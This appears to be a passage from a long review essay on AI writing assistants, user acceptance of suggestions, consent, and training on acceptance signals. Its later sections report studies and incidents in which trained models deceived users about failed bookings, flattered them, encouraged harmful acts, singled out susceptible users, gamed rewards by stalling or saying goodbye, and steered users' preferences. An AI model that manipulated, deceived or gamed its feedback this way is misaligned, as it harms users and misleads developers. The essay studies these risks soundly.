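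In the replay interviews, writers saw their own sessions but not how readers interpreted the resulting text. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor that shows people, as they write, how similar their text is to the AI's suggestion. Four students who tried it while thinking aloud seemed to become more aware of what they were reusing. That is too few people to show whether awareness changes what writers keep, and text can resemble a suggestion without misrepresenting the writer.

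### Giving a reason before accepting

Warnings give people information but don't require them to use it. Some researchers have instead added a step that people must complete before they can accept anything.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in a university data science course. Students spent 20 minutes drafting a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for revising it. The researchers designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and the fourth recommended a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

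One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. This requirement reduced acceptance of the flawed suggestions from 65 to 41 per cent. It did not significantly change acceptance of the sound ones, which was 81 per cent without reasons and 86 per cent with them, so it made students more selective rather than more suspicious of every suggestion.

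Extra clicks alone didn't seem to help. In a third group, students could accept the whole list at once, an option many commercial assistants offer, and 32 per cent did. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31 per cent still accepted all eight, compared with 16 per cent of those who had to give reasons. All the students had also seen a note saying that AI content can include mistakes, but many still accepted invented references.

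It isn't clear why the requirement worked. It may have helped that writing a reason takes time, or that being asked for one hints that something is wrong. The reasons were often superficial. Many students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote something like "it's reasonable", and only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false, while more objected that it didn't fit their argument. Half of the suggestions were deliberately bad, far more than a student would normally see, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the percentages.

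The kind of question users are asked may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would change if a step were different, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. But people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, and asking both kinds seemed no better and possibly worse. Developers therefore can't choose between such steps just by asking users which they prefer.

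These experiments concern suggestions that are wrong or unsuitable. The sentence about lonely teenagers may be true, and it fits the essay. If asked for a reason, the writer could sincerely answer that it is a good point. She would have checked the sentence without noticing that the assistant had offered her nothing on the other side. She might even persuade herself further by having to defend each critical suggestion. Nobody has tested the effect of requiring reasons when the assistant is slanted. In that case, it might be better to ask the writer what the last few suggestions have left out.

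### Labelling the AI's words

Another approach is to keep the AI's contribution visible. Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (*The HaLLMark Effect*, 2023) built an editor that highlights text pasted from GPT-4 in orange, shows its share of the document in a pie chart, and shows on a timeline when the writer asked for help. Writers can also mark a passage in green if they think the AI influenced it.

Thirteen creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story with this editor and 20 minutes on another with an ordinary chat window beside the text. GPT-4's own words made up an average of 13.7 per cent of the story without the labels and 3.5 per cent with them. Even allowing for the small sample, the labels seem to have greatly reduced how much of its wording the writers kept.

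But the writers asked the AI for new material about as often in both conditions. The software removed the orange highlight from anything they reworded, and one writer said the display "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". Some of the decline may therefore reflect AI ideas that writers kept in the story but reworded. The writers marked only 3 per cent of their text as influenced by the AI, and no one independently checked that figure.

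Losing the label when text is reworded is a serious limitation, because people are especially bad at remembering that an idea came from an AI once they have put it into their own words. It also gives writers a reason to reword. In the running example, the display would highlight the 28 accepted words but leave the sentences about the nephew plain, although the assistant had raised their subject. To show this influence, a text editor would have to keep a passage linked to the suggestion that came before it, even after the writer had changed every word.

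### Making the text feel like the writer's own

The labels also made writers more comfortable publishing the story under their own names. Their average rating rose from 3.4 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, though the estimates are imprecise. Hoque and colleagues call this ownership, but the survey question measures something closer to declared authorship. A writer might be willing to sign a story because she can show how little of it the AI wrote, even if she feels no more attached to it.

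Other researchers have tried to raise psychological ownership directly, often by getting people to contribute more. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, people rated their ownership of a short story at 1.8 out of 7 when they had given the AI a three-word prompt. The rating rose to 3.9 with a prompt of 50 to 100 words and to 4.6 with one of 150 to 200 words, about as long as the story itself. Even longer prompts did not raise it further. When people wrote the story without AI, the rating was 6.3.

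A follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tested two ways to make short prompts tedious to submit. People who wrote fewer than 150 words had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The typical prompt grew from 15 words to 35 with the button and 49 with the slider. Ownership rose from about 28 points out of 100 to 41 with the button and 48 with the slider.

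Some of that increase in ownership was probably justified, since the stories also became more similar to the prompts. But ownership was more closely related to mental demand than to prompt length. One participant felt "a slightly deeper connection" to the story after moving the slider, "since I sort of had to work for it", though moving a slider adds nothing to a story. In a second experiment, with new participants, the AI also suggested ways to expand the prompt. People wrote about 100 more words than in the first experiment but didn't feel significantly more ownership. Neither experiment measured acceptance, because the AI wrote every story and people couldn't reject a story.

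Who writes first also seems to matter. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that helps people reply to others who are seeking mental health support. Some participants who edited text supplied by the system felt more like proofreaders than authors. One said ownership was most secure when they drafted the reply themselves and the AI then strengthened it.

*COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that leads the user through planning, drafting and revision, repeatedly asking for their opinions and experiences. Fourteen graduate students each wrote one blog post with it and another with a standard chatbot and document editor. They felt more ownership of the post written with the new assistant and thought it expressed their perspective better. Outside readers also found more personal experience and unusual ideas in these posts, which suggests that the writers had contributed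 more. But during brainstorming the assistant also offered options for content and asked users which appealed to them, so a slanted version could steer people through those options while they felt thoroughly involved.

Personalisation is the clearest case in which ownership and acceptance increase together. In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people wrote an email without help, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI "coach" called Emma. Compared with the email, ownership on a seven-point scale was about one point lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the letter, so presenting the AI as a coach did not prevent the loss. These comparisons are uncertain because the tasks also differed.

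A randomly chosen half of the participants received suggestions that imitated a sample of their own writing. This raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points and increased the share of AI text in their finished documents by about five percentage points, from roughly 30 per cent. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a suggestion in the writer's own voice feels like an extension of what she is saying. That may well be right, and a suggestion that sounds like her does serve her better in one respect.

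However, imitating the writer's style also removes a clue that many participants in the source-memory study said they had relied on. If the assistant had suggested the line about lonely teenagers in her phrasing but with the same slant, she might have been more likely to keep it and less likely to remember later that it wasn't hers.

### Consent when ownership and influence rise together

On the acceptance view, the writers in the warning study consented to issue the AI paragraphs. They saw the words, were invited to change them, dismissed two warnings and still chose them over their own. A defender of the view should also support requiring users to give reasons, because users are then less likely to accept text they have only half read. But feelings of ownership don't matter to consent on this view, so increasing them doesn't make weak consent stronger.

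The unnoticed-influence view depends more on why the warnings failed. If writers understood the distortion and accepted it, their consent is valid. But the distortion fails Saghai's test if they couldn't see it in their own paragraphs, even if the provider disclosed what it knew, because people can't easily resist an influence they can't find. The view therefore supports measures that make an influence easier to find, such as lasting labels or feedback from readers. Personalisation should count as a possible step backwards unless the assistant also shows where its suggestions came from and which way they lean.

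Anyone who holds the reflective-endorsement view has to decide which of a writer's judgements to trust. Most writers objected to seeming more extreme when researchers asked about it in general, but they approved of the particular paragraphs that had this effect. Neither answer is fully informed, because writers didn't consider the benefits in the first case or how readers saw the text in the second. The proposed experiment would give writers both kinds of information before asking them again. Giving a brief written reason is a much weaker form of reflection, especially when the reason is just "it's reasonable".

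This view is also the most vulnerable to features that increase the sense of ownership, because it depends on whether the writer would feel alienated from the text. Someone who has worked hard on a prompt, or who reads a suggestion in her own style, is less likely to feel alienated, even if the assistant has shifted her opinion.

Developers can test whether such a feature also reduces influence by giving some writers a slanted assistant and others a balanced one, each with and without the feature, and then comparing the essays and the writers' opinions. If the feature makes people feel more like authors but the slant affects them just as much, it has made their acceptance look more like consent than it is.

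## How well acceptance measures what the user wanted

Acceptance might be good evidence of what people wanted even where it falls short of consent, and software can log it without asking anyone to do extra work. But if the logged acceptances consistently differ from what people wanted, a developer who trains on them will pass the error on to everyone who uses the next version.

### From a keystroke to a changed assistant

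The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Applied to a log of user behaviour, it has four steps:

1. The software records what the assistant showed and whether the user kept it, copied it, edited it, rated it or ignored it.
2. The developer turns each record into a label, such as "good" for an answer the user copied.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the labels, so that it gives higher scores to outputs like the ones people chose.
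4. The developer trains the assistant to produce outputs with high scores, often with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

When people have compared two outputs, the third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a person will choose A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

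Suppose the reward model gives the sentence about lonely teenagers a score of 2 and a sentence about friends abroad a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that someone will choose the sentence about teenagers is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores would not change it. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, but the formula has no term for why someone chose one sentence over the other.

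A writer using autocomplete sees one suggested sentence and either keeps it or doesn't, rather than comparing two. The developer can train a reward model to predict whether she will keep it, or use her decision directly as the reward.

### Training on the Tab key

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a Tab model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the tab key to accept it. Cursor trains the model directly on these decisions, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day.

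In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size. Cursor needs only one and a half to two hours to release an updated model and collect the data for the next step.

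The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer that they didn't want. Acceptance seems to be a good measure of that kind of improvement.

Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. The team also checks whether the model's edits stay in the code and whether users send a dissatisfied reply. These checks catch some changes of mind that the keystroke accepting a suggestion can't show. Programmers also tend to find out when code doesn't work, but no similar failure alerts a writer who keeps a one-sided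 sentence.

Composer still learned to raise its score without improving its work. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues' argument that a higher reward means a better model depends on a demanding condition, "if our reward truly captures what users want".

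### What users agreed to

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, announced in March 2026 that from 24 April it would train AI models on data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. The data include "outputs accepted or modified by you" and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Business and enterprise accounts are exempt. GitHub had already trained on Microsoft employees' interactions, and it cites higher acceptance rates as one sign that this worked. Those interactions probably included acceptances, in which case the same behaviour was both training data and evidence that the training worked.

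GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains that users who don't opt out grant the company and its affiliates a licence to train on their inputs and outputs. Opting out stops only future collection. In the UK and the European Economic Area, GitHub's legal basis is "legitimate interest", which is an alternative to consent under data protection law.

Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to train on prompts, code and "editor actions" if the user has turned Privacy Mode off. New users choose whether to allow this when they create an account, according to a guide by the privacy firm DeleteMe. The guide's author allowed training by accident.

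In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic told existing users of Claude that they would have to choose whether to allow training on their data to keep using it after 8 October 2025. The company keeps data for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days if not. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move away from opting in, because the new policy permits training unless the user disables it. Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that training by default is now normal among the major consumer chatbots.

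A separate setting is better than a clause deep in the terms of service, because it covers only training. But a user who leaves the setting alone could agree, not care or never have seen it. GitHub thanks those who "choose to help us improve our models", yet its program also includes people who have never opened the settings page. On Bolinger's account, behaviour can give permission only if people generally know that it does, and few people would expect doing nothing to have that effect. Requiring an answer, as Anthropic did, at least makes the user do something.

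Developers tend to take users' silence as agreement when they ignore the training setting, but often as rejection when they ignore a suggestion.

### When silence counts as dislike

In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source guide to this kind of training, the software records an acceptance if the user presses the tab key. It records a rejection if the user makes some other edit or ten seconds pass without a tab press. It therefore counts a good suggestion as rejected when a programmer spends eleven seconds checking it.

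Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, set out a model of this problem, using copying as their example:

copy = preference × action

Each term is either 0 or 1. Preference is 1 if the user likes the response, and action is 1 if she would copy a response she liked. She copies only if both are 1. There are three ways to get a 0, and they look the same in the log: she dislikes this response but would have copied one she liked, she likes it but doesn't bother to copy it, or she dislikes it and wouldn't have copied it anyway.

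People also copy some kinds of response much more than others. They may paste a factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a conversational reply, even if they enjoyed it. In the invented figures below, users like 60 of every 100 responses of each kind, but they copy 30 of the 60 factual answers they like and only 3 of the 60 conversational replies.

| Kind of response | Liked | Copied | Not copied | Liked among those not copied |
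|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 (43%) |
| Conversational replies | 60 | 3 | 97 | 57 (59%) |

A developer who treats every uncopied response as disliked will get 87 of these 200 labels wrong. The factual answers will also look ten times as good as the conversation, although people liked both equally.

Wang and colleagues' method estimates two quantities for each response, the chance p that the user likes it and the chance t that she would act on liking it. The chance that she liked a response she didn't copy is then:

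p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

For the conversational replies, the probability that the user liked an uncopied reply is (0.6 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.03), or 59 per cent, as in the table. The reward model then counts each uncopied reply as partly liked instead of disliked.

To test the method, the researchers took three sets of rated responses and hid most of the ratings to imitate a log of copies. They used R² to measure how well each reward model recovered the ratings, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average. Treating silence as dislike gave 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55 on the three sets, while the new method gave 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79. Treating silence as dislike does the most harm when people seldom react. On one set, the gap in R² between the two methods was about 0.65 when only a tenth of the liked responses led to a copy, and about 0.10 when nine-tenths did.

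Estimating p and t is difficult. A copy rate of 3 per cent could equally mean that users like 60 per cent of the replies and act on 5 per cent of those, or that they like 5 per cent and act on 60 per cent of those. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated chances are correct. The experiments suggest that the estimates can be useful, but they were simulations in which users never copied a response they disliked.

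### When acceptance means only that the user didn't object

People sometimes keep AI suggestions they don't especially want. The interviewed writers often asked themselves only whether they disagreed with a suggestion, and some kept sentences that merely didn't contradict the rest of the essay.

Suppose a writer sees 100 suggestions. Twenty express what she wanted to say, and she keeps 15 of them. She has no objection to another 50 and keeps 20 of those. She disagrees with the remaining 30 and keeps none. The log records 35 acceptances, but only 15 of them (43 per cent) express what she wanted to say.

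The method for correcting for silence assumes that every copy expresses a preference, so it would count all 35 as liked and miss the error. It can raise the estimated share of liked responses above the share copied, to allow for people who like a response without copying it, but it can never lower the estimate below that share. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the assumption about copying, but their example of how it might fail is a misclick. Misclicks are mostly random, so they tend to add noise. Keeping whatever one doesn't object to could instead bias the measure towards safe, agreeable sentences that few people would bother to delete.

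Acceptance is a reasonable measure of what the user wanted when she only wants something good enough, as people often do. This is the case for a line of routine code or an email confirming a meeting, where she mainly wants to save time. Acceptance is less reliable for an essay about her own opinions, because she may accept a sentence she doesn't mind in place of one she would have cared about.

The model also depends on the assumption that the user already had the preference before she saw the suggestion. If the suggestion persuaded her, her acceptance reflects what she wanted when she pressed the key but is misleading about what she wanted when she sat down to write.

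In the social media experiment, the two groups of assisted writers should have begun with similar opinions. Yet a developer with only one assistant's log would see writers accepting either praise of social media or criticism of it, depending on which view that assistant favoured. Collecting more data from the same assistant wouldn't correct that impression. The developer would have to vary what the assistant suggests, or ask some writers for their next point before showing them any suggestions.

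### Swapped answers and wrong labels

Explicit comparisons avoid the problem of silence, but people may not keep track of which answer they preferred. *Aligning to Illusions* reports an experiment in which 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. After four of the choices, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected, and they had to explain why they chose it. They failed to object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

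One person had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is associated with the planet Venus. The swapped response wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate". But only 21 per cent of the explanations drew on the swapped response. Another 35 per cent fitted the original choice, so some people who didn't object evidently remembered something of what they had picked. Most of the other explanations were too vague to classify.

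The 91 per cent is not an error rate for training labels, because the swap came after the choice, when a real pipeline would already have recorded the original click. The result discredits people's explanations much more than their labels. It should worry a company that trains on written reasons, or one that asks people to confirm their earlier choices and treats a lack of objection as agreement.

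Labels may also be unreliable for other reasons. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56 per cent of pairs, when guessing would have given 50. Some of the disagreement could come from differences in taste or from pairs in which neither response was clearly better.

A second experiment tested how much wrong labels matter by reversing some of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons and training reward models on the result. The measure was the average gap between a model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. It took 16 per cent wrong labels to halve the gap for a small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. Commercial reward models are larger still and may tolerate more wrong labels.

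The usual quality check, how often the model ranks pairs correctly, showed little of the damage. The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent reversed. The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain this. If a quarter of the labels are wrong in the earlier example, the 73 per cent preference for the sentence about teenagers appears as (0.75 × 73) + (0.25 × 27), or about 62 per cent, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5 instead of 1. The same sentence still scores higher, so counting correct rankings doesn't reveal that the gap has shrunk.

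The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the clearest winners left the signal largely intact, but reversing them on the closest 30 per cent nearly destroyed it. If people mostly keep what they merely don't mind when nothing better is on offer, the errors in acceptance data may also be concentrated in the close cases.

### Asking people instead

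Asking users what they want may not give developers an accurate answer, because people don't always know. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of hypothetical emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. The emails differed in urgency, the effort of writing them, the sender's importance and whether they were routine. Across 750 comparisons, effort influenced people's choices most, and urgency made no difference overall. Yet when participants ranked the four factors, urgency came first.

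A rule based on those rankings predicted 57.7 per cent of the choices. A rule that weighted all four factors equally predicted 58.9 per cent, and one based on people's behaviour predicted 61.3 per cent. Lai and colleagues conclude that developers should learn from behaviour rather than surveys.

This is a fair but limited point in favour of acceptance data. People in the study chose between imaginary emails, so nobody accepted or rejected any text. Even the best rule was wrong nearly four times in ten. The study also shows that people misjudge why they want help, but they may still be able to tell whether a particular sentence expresses their opinion.

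Users also give feedback without being asked, by replying to a chatbot with praise, complaints or corrections. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that more than half of users' messages later in long conversations contained such feedback, though little of it was positive. This feedback is hard to identify automatically. When an AI model sorted messages into positive feedback, negative feedback and neither, its labels matched the researchers' only 55 per cent of the time.

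Praise was a doubtful measure of quality. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. Their praise accurately reflected what they wanted, but a developer has good reason not to train on it.

Training on the feedback gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues rewarded one model for responses like those users had praised and penalised it for responses like those users had complained about. Its score stayed the same on a set of short questions but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on harder ones. Another model improved on the short questions.

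Pooling everyone's reactions may be part of the problem, since one person's complaint that an answer is too long is little evidence of what others want. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) keep each user's revision requests separate and look for changes the same person repeatedly asks for. An AI judge usually preferred the adjusted responses. But the 40 users were simulations with fixed profiles, so the test can't show what happens when a conversation changes what someone wants.

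### Preferences read from eyes and mouse movements

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that only 1 to 3 per cent of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers tested whether a reward model could work without such clicks. While 59 participants chatted with AI models, a web page recorded the position of the mouse, and their webcams tracked where they were looking, about ten times a second. Participants also chose which of two responses they preferred, and the researchers used these choices as the target for prediction.

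A reward model that used only the text predicted these choices with 55 per cent accuracy. Adding eye and mouse movements raised this to 64 per cent. Mouse movements were more useful than eye movements, probably because people have to scroll through long responses to read them.

More than a third of the predictions were still wrong, and a movement can have several causes. The writer might linger over the sentence about lonely teenagers because she likes it, because it upsets her or because she is working out whether it is true. Chang and colleagues could check their predictions against explicit choices, but a developer who records only movements could not.

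Here there is no act of acceptance to interpret. The acceptance view requires a signal that people understand and can easily avoid giving, but nobody can read a response without looking at it. The participants had agreed to the recording. A company that did the same with mouse movements, which any web page can already record, would have to ask for permission separately, because nothing its users did while reading could count as giving it.

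## Whether training on acceptance rewards changing the user

Keystrokes, ratings and eye movements all come from people who have already seen the assistant's suggestions. If those suggestions can shift what people will accept, a model trained on acceptance can improve its score by making users more willing to accept the text it produces, as well as by producing text closer to what they want.

If nudging a writer early in a session leads her to accept more suggestions later, and the developer rewards the total number accepted, training will favour the nudge, even if nobody intends to change her.

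### Twenty suggestions

Suppose the writer is planning a longer essay about friends abroad and works with one of two assistants, each of which shows her 20 suggestions. In this invented example, a faithful assistant helps with the essay she has in mind, and she accepts 30 per cent of its suggestions throughout. A steering assistant keeps raising loneliness. Her acceptance rate starts at only 25 per cent because that isn't her subject, but each suggestion makes her a little more receptive to the next. The rate rises by two percentage points per suggestion until it reaches 45 per cent at the eleventh, and then stays there.

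The faithful assistant gets 20 × 0.30 = 6 acceptances. The steering assistant gets 11 × 0.35 = 3.85 from its first 11 suggestions, which are accepted at an average rate of 35 per cent, and 9 × 0.45 = 4.05 from the rest, for a total of 7.9.

| Suggestions counted | Faithful assistant | Steering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| The first six | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| All 20 | 6.00 | 7.90 |

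A developer who rewards only the user's response to the first suggestion will favour the faithful assistant, but one who rewards the whole session will favour the steering assistant, even though it gave the user less of the help she came for. The number of steps over which training adds up the reward is called the horizon, and here the two assistants earn the same total reward at a horizon of six.

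Training on acceptance could also reward much weaker steering. Without the ceiling, a rise of just over half a point per suggestion would be enough for steering to earn the higher total reward over 20 suggestions. Over five suggestions, the rise would have to exceed two and a half points.

Training on acceptance can reward changing how carefully a user reads, as well as changing her opinions. People who trust an assistant enough to stop reading its suggestions to the end, as two of the interviewed writers did, will also accept more of them.

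### Preferences that an AI can change

The usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, a person is always in some "cognitive state" θ, which covers whatever affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. Two expressions do most of the work:

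T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) and R_θ(s, a, s′)

The first is the probability that the AI's action a takes the world from state s to s′ and the person from cognitive state θ to θ′. The second is the score a person in state θ gives that step. The same person can therefore score the same step differently before and after the AI has influenced her.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such material and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each further one at +100. The running total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if the horizon is longer than two steps.

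Carroll and colleagues define an AI as having influenced a person if the person's preferences would probably have developed differently had the AI done nothing. They also prove that, in simple cases where one action permanently changes the person, taking that action is optimal over a long enough horizon if it makes a higher long-run average score possible. The same reasoning applies to the steering assistant, since the writer ends up accepting 45 per cent of its suggestions instead of 30.

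The obvious remedy is to choose more carefully whose judgement counts. They compare eight ways of doing so and find a problem with each.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as the person judges it at the time | It favours converting Bob |
| Final reward | Every step as the person judges it at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
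| Initial reward | Every step as the person would have judged it at the start | It can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts reward | Every step as the person would have judged it had the AI done nothing | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided preferences develop as they would without the AI | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
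| Myopic reward | The next step only | Some influence pays immediately, as clickbait does |
| Privileged reward | The judgement of one set of preferences declared correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | An outcome that every version of the person likes at least as much as having no AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Serving a person's initial preferences can do them serious harm, even though it looks safe. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, though he would hate a poet's life. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into that life and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

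These problems arise because choosing an objective requires deciding which influences are legitimate, and the numbers alone can't settle that. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe an influence that seems welcome, such as an AI offering Bob piano lessons that he dreads now but will later be glad of. The numbers also don't show whether Bob agreed to be changed. The researchers acknowledge that their model can't directly represent what people want to happen to their own preferences.

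### Training on simulated users

The first detailed experiments on this incentive used simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from other language models playing users. After each round of conversations, training made the model more likely to give responses like those rated well and less likely to give responses like those rated badly.

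Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the failure. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

These are mostly ways of pleasing or deceiving users as they are, but a third setting comes closer to changing them. A user wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice. In the simulation, a user who went ahead would enjoy it and might then rate the chatbot's later messages more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. This matches the pattern in the 20 suggestions, with influence first and better ratings afterwards, but the researchers built the possible rise in ratings into the simulation and call the set-up unrealistic.

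The most worrying result for consent is that the model learned to target the few simulated users who would reward harmful advice. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, it recognised them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. A developer who checks only for a general slant could miss steering aimed at a few susceptible people, and so would not know to disclose it.

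Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and started discouraging people from making them.

The results show that ordinary training can produce such strategies when they increase reward, but not how often they would do so with real people. The conversations also had horizons of only one or two steps, because training became unstable over longer ones.

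### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

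The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data, together weakened the main reward, which had kept the model from flattering people too much. It says user feedback can favour agreeable responses and so probably made the flattery worse.

User approval then affected the decision to release the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the model based on the users' response. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks "including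 thumbs up data at all is risky".

The episode shows that training on approval can change a widely used model in ways its developer didn't want. OpenAI's account gives no evidence that the model changed its users, or that it learned to change them to earn better ratings later. Telling people what they already like to hear is enough to explain the ratings.

A small bias towards agreement can grow quickly in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) represents the strength of optimisation with a number N, where larger values favour the highest-scoring responses more strongly. Suppose one draft in ten is flattering and flattering drafts always score highest. A system that picks the best of eight drafts will then pick a flattering one 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent, of the time.

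### Evidence from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Meta, whose chatbot lets users mark a response with a heart. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict these "Love" reactions and combined it, at varying weights, with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

With the highest weight, Love reactions rose by 28 per cent, from roughly 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, while the helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said "bye" in 2.8 per cent of responses, up from 0.7 per cent, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In some cases it kept saying goodbye to someone who was still typing. The chatbot can collect hearts by exploiting this habit, without any change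 in the user.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for something closer to a change in users. The study used an AI classifier on more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier flagged those in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming that a partner was a narcissist or scripting a break-up message. Users rated the flagged conversations more favourably than average.

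Some users sent messages the assistant had drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this kind of harm got much lower ratings than average. But when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average, and most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. Low ratings were therefore a less reliable warning of harm when the assistant had changed someone's mind than when it had led to an action they regretted. These are correlations, and they don't show how the same people would have rated a different response.

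The favourable ratings may not carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues also used a standard reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite such distortion. The share of harmful responses did not change much. A reward model with a broader purpose evidently doesn't have to favour the responses that users rate highly.

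### When the faithful version loses

The studies by Röttger and colleagues show that a more accurate writing assistant can be at a disadvantage when judged by acceptance. After finding that warnings didn't help, the researchers tried to directly reduce one distortion, AI text's tendency to make writers seem more politically extreme. Their third study had 769 writers and 2,543 readers.

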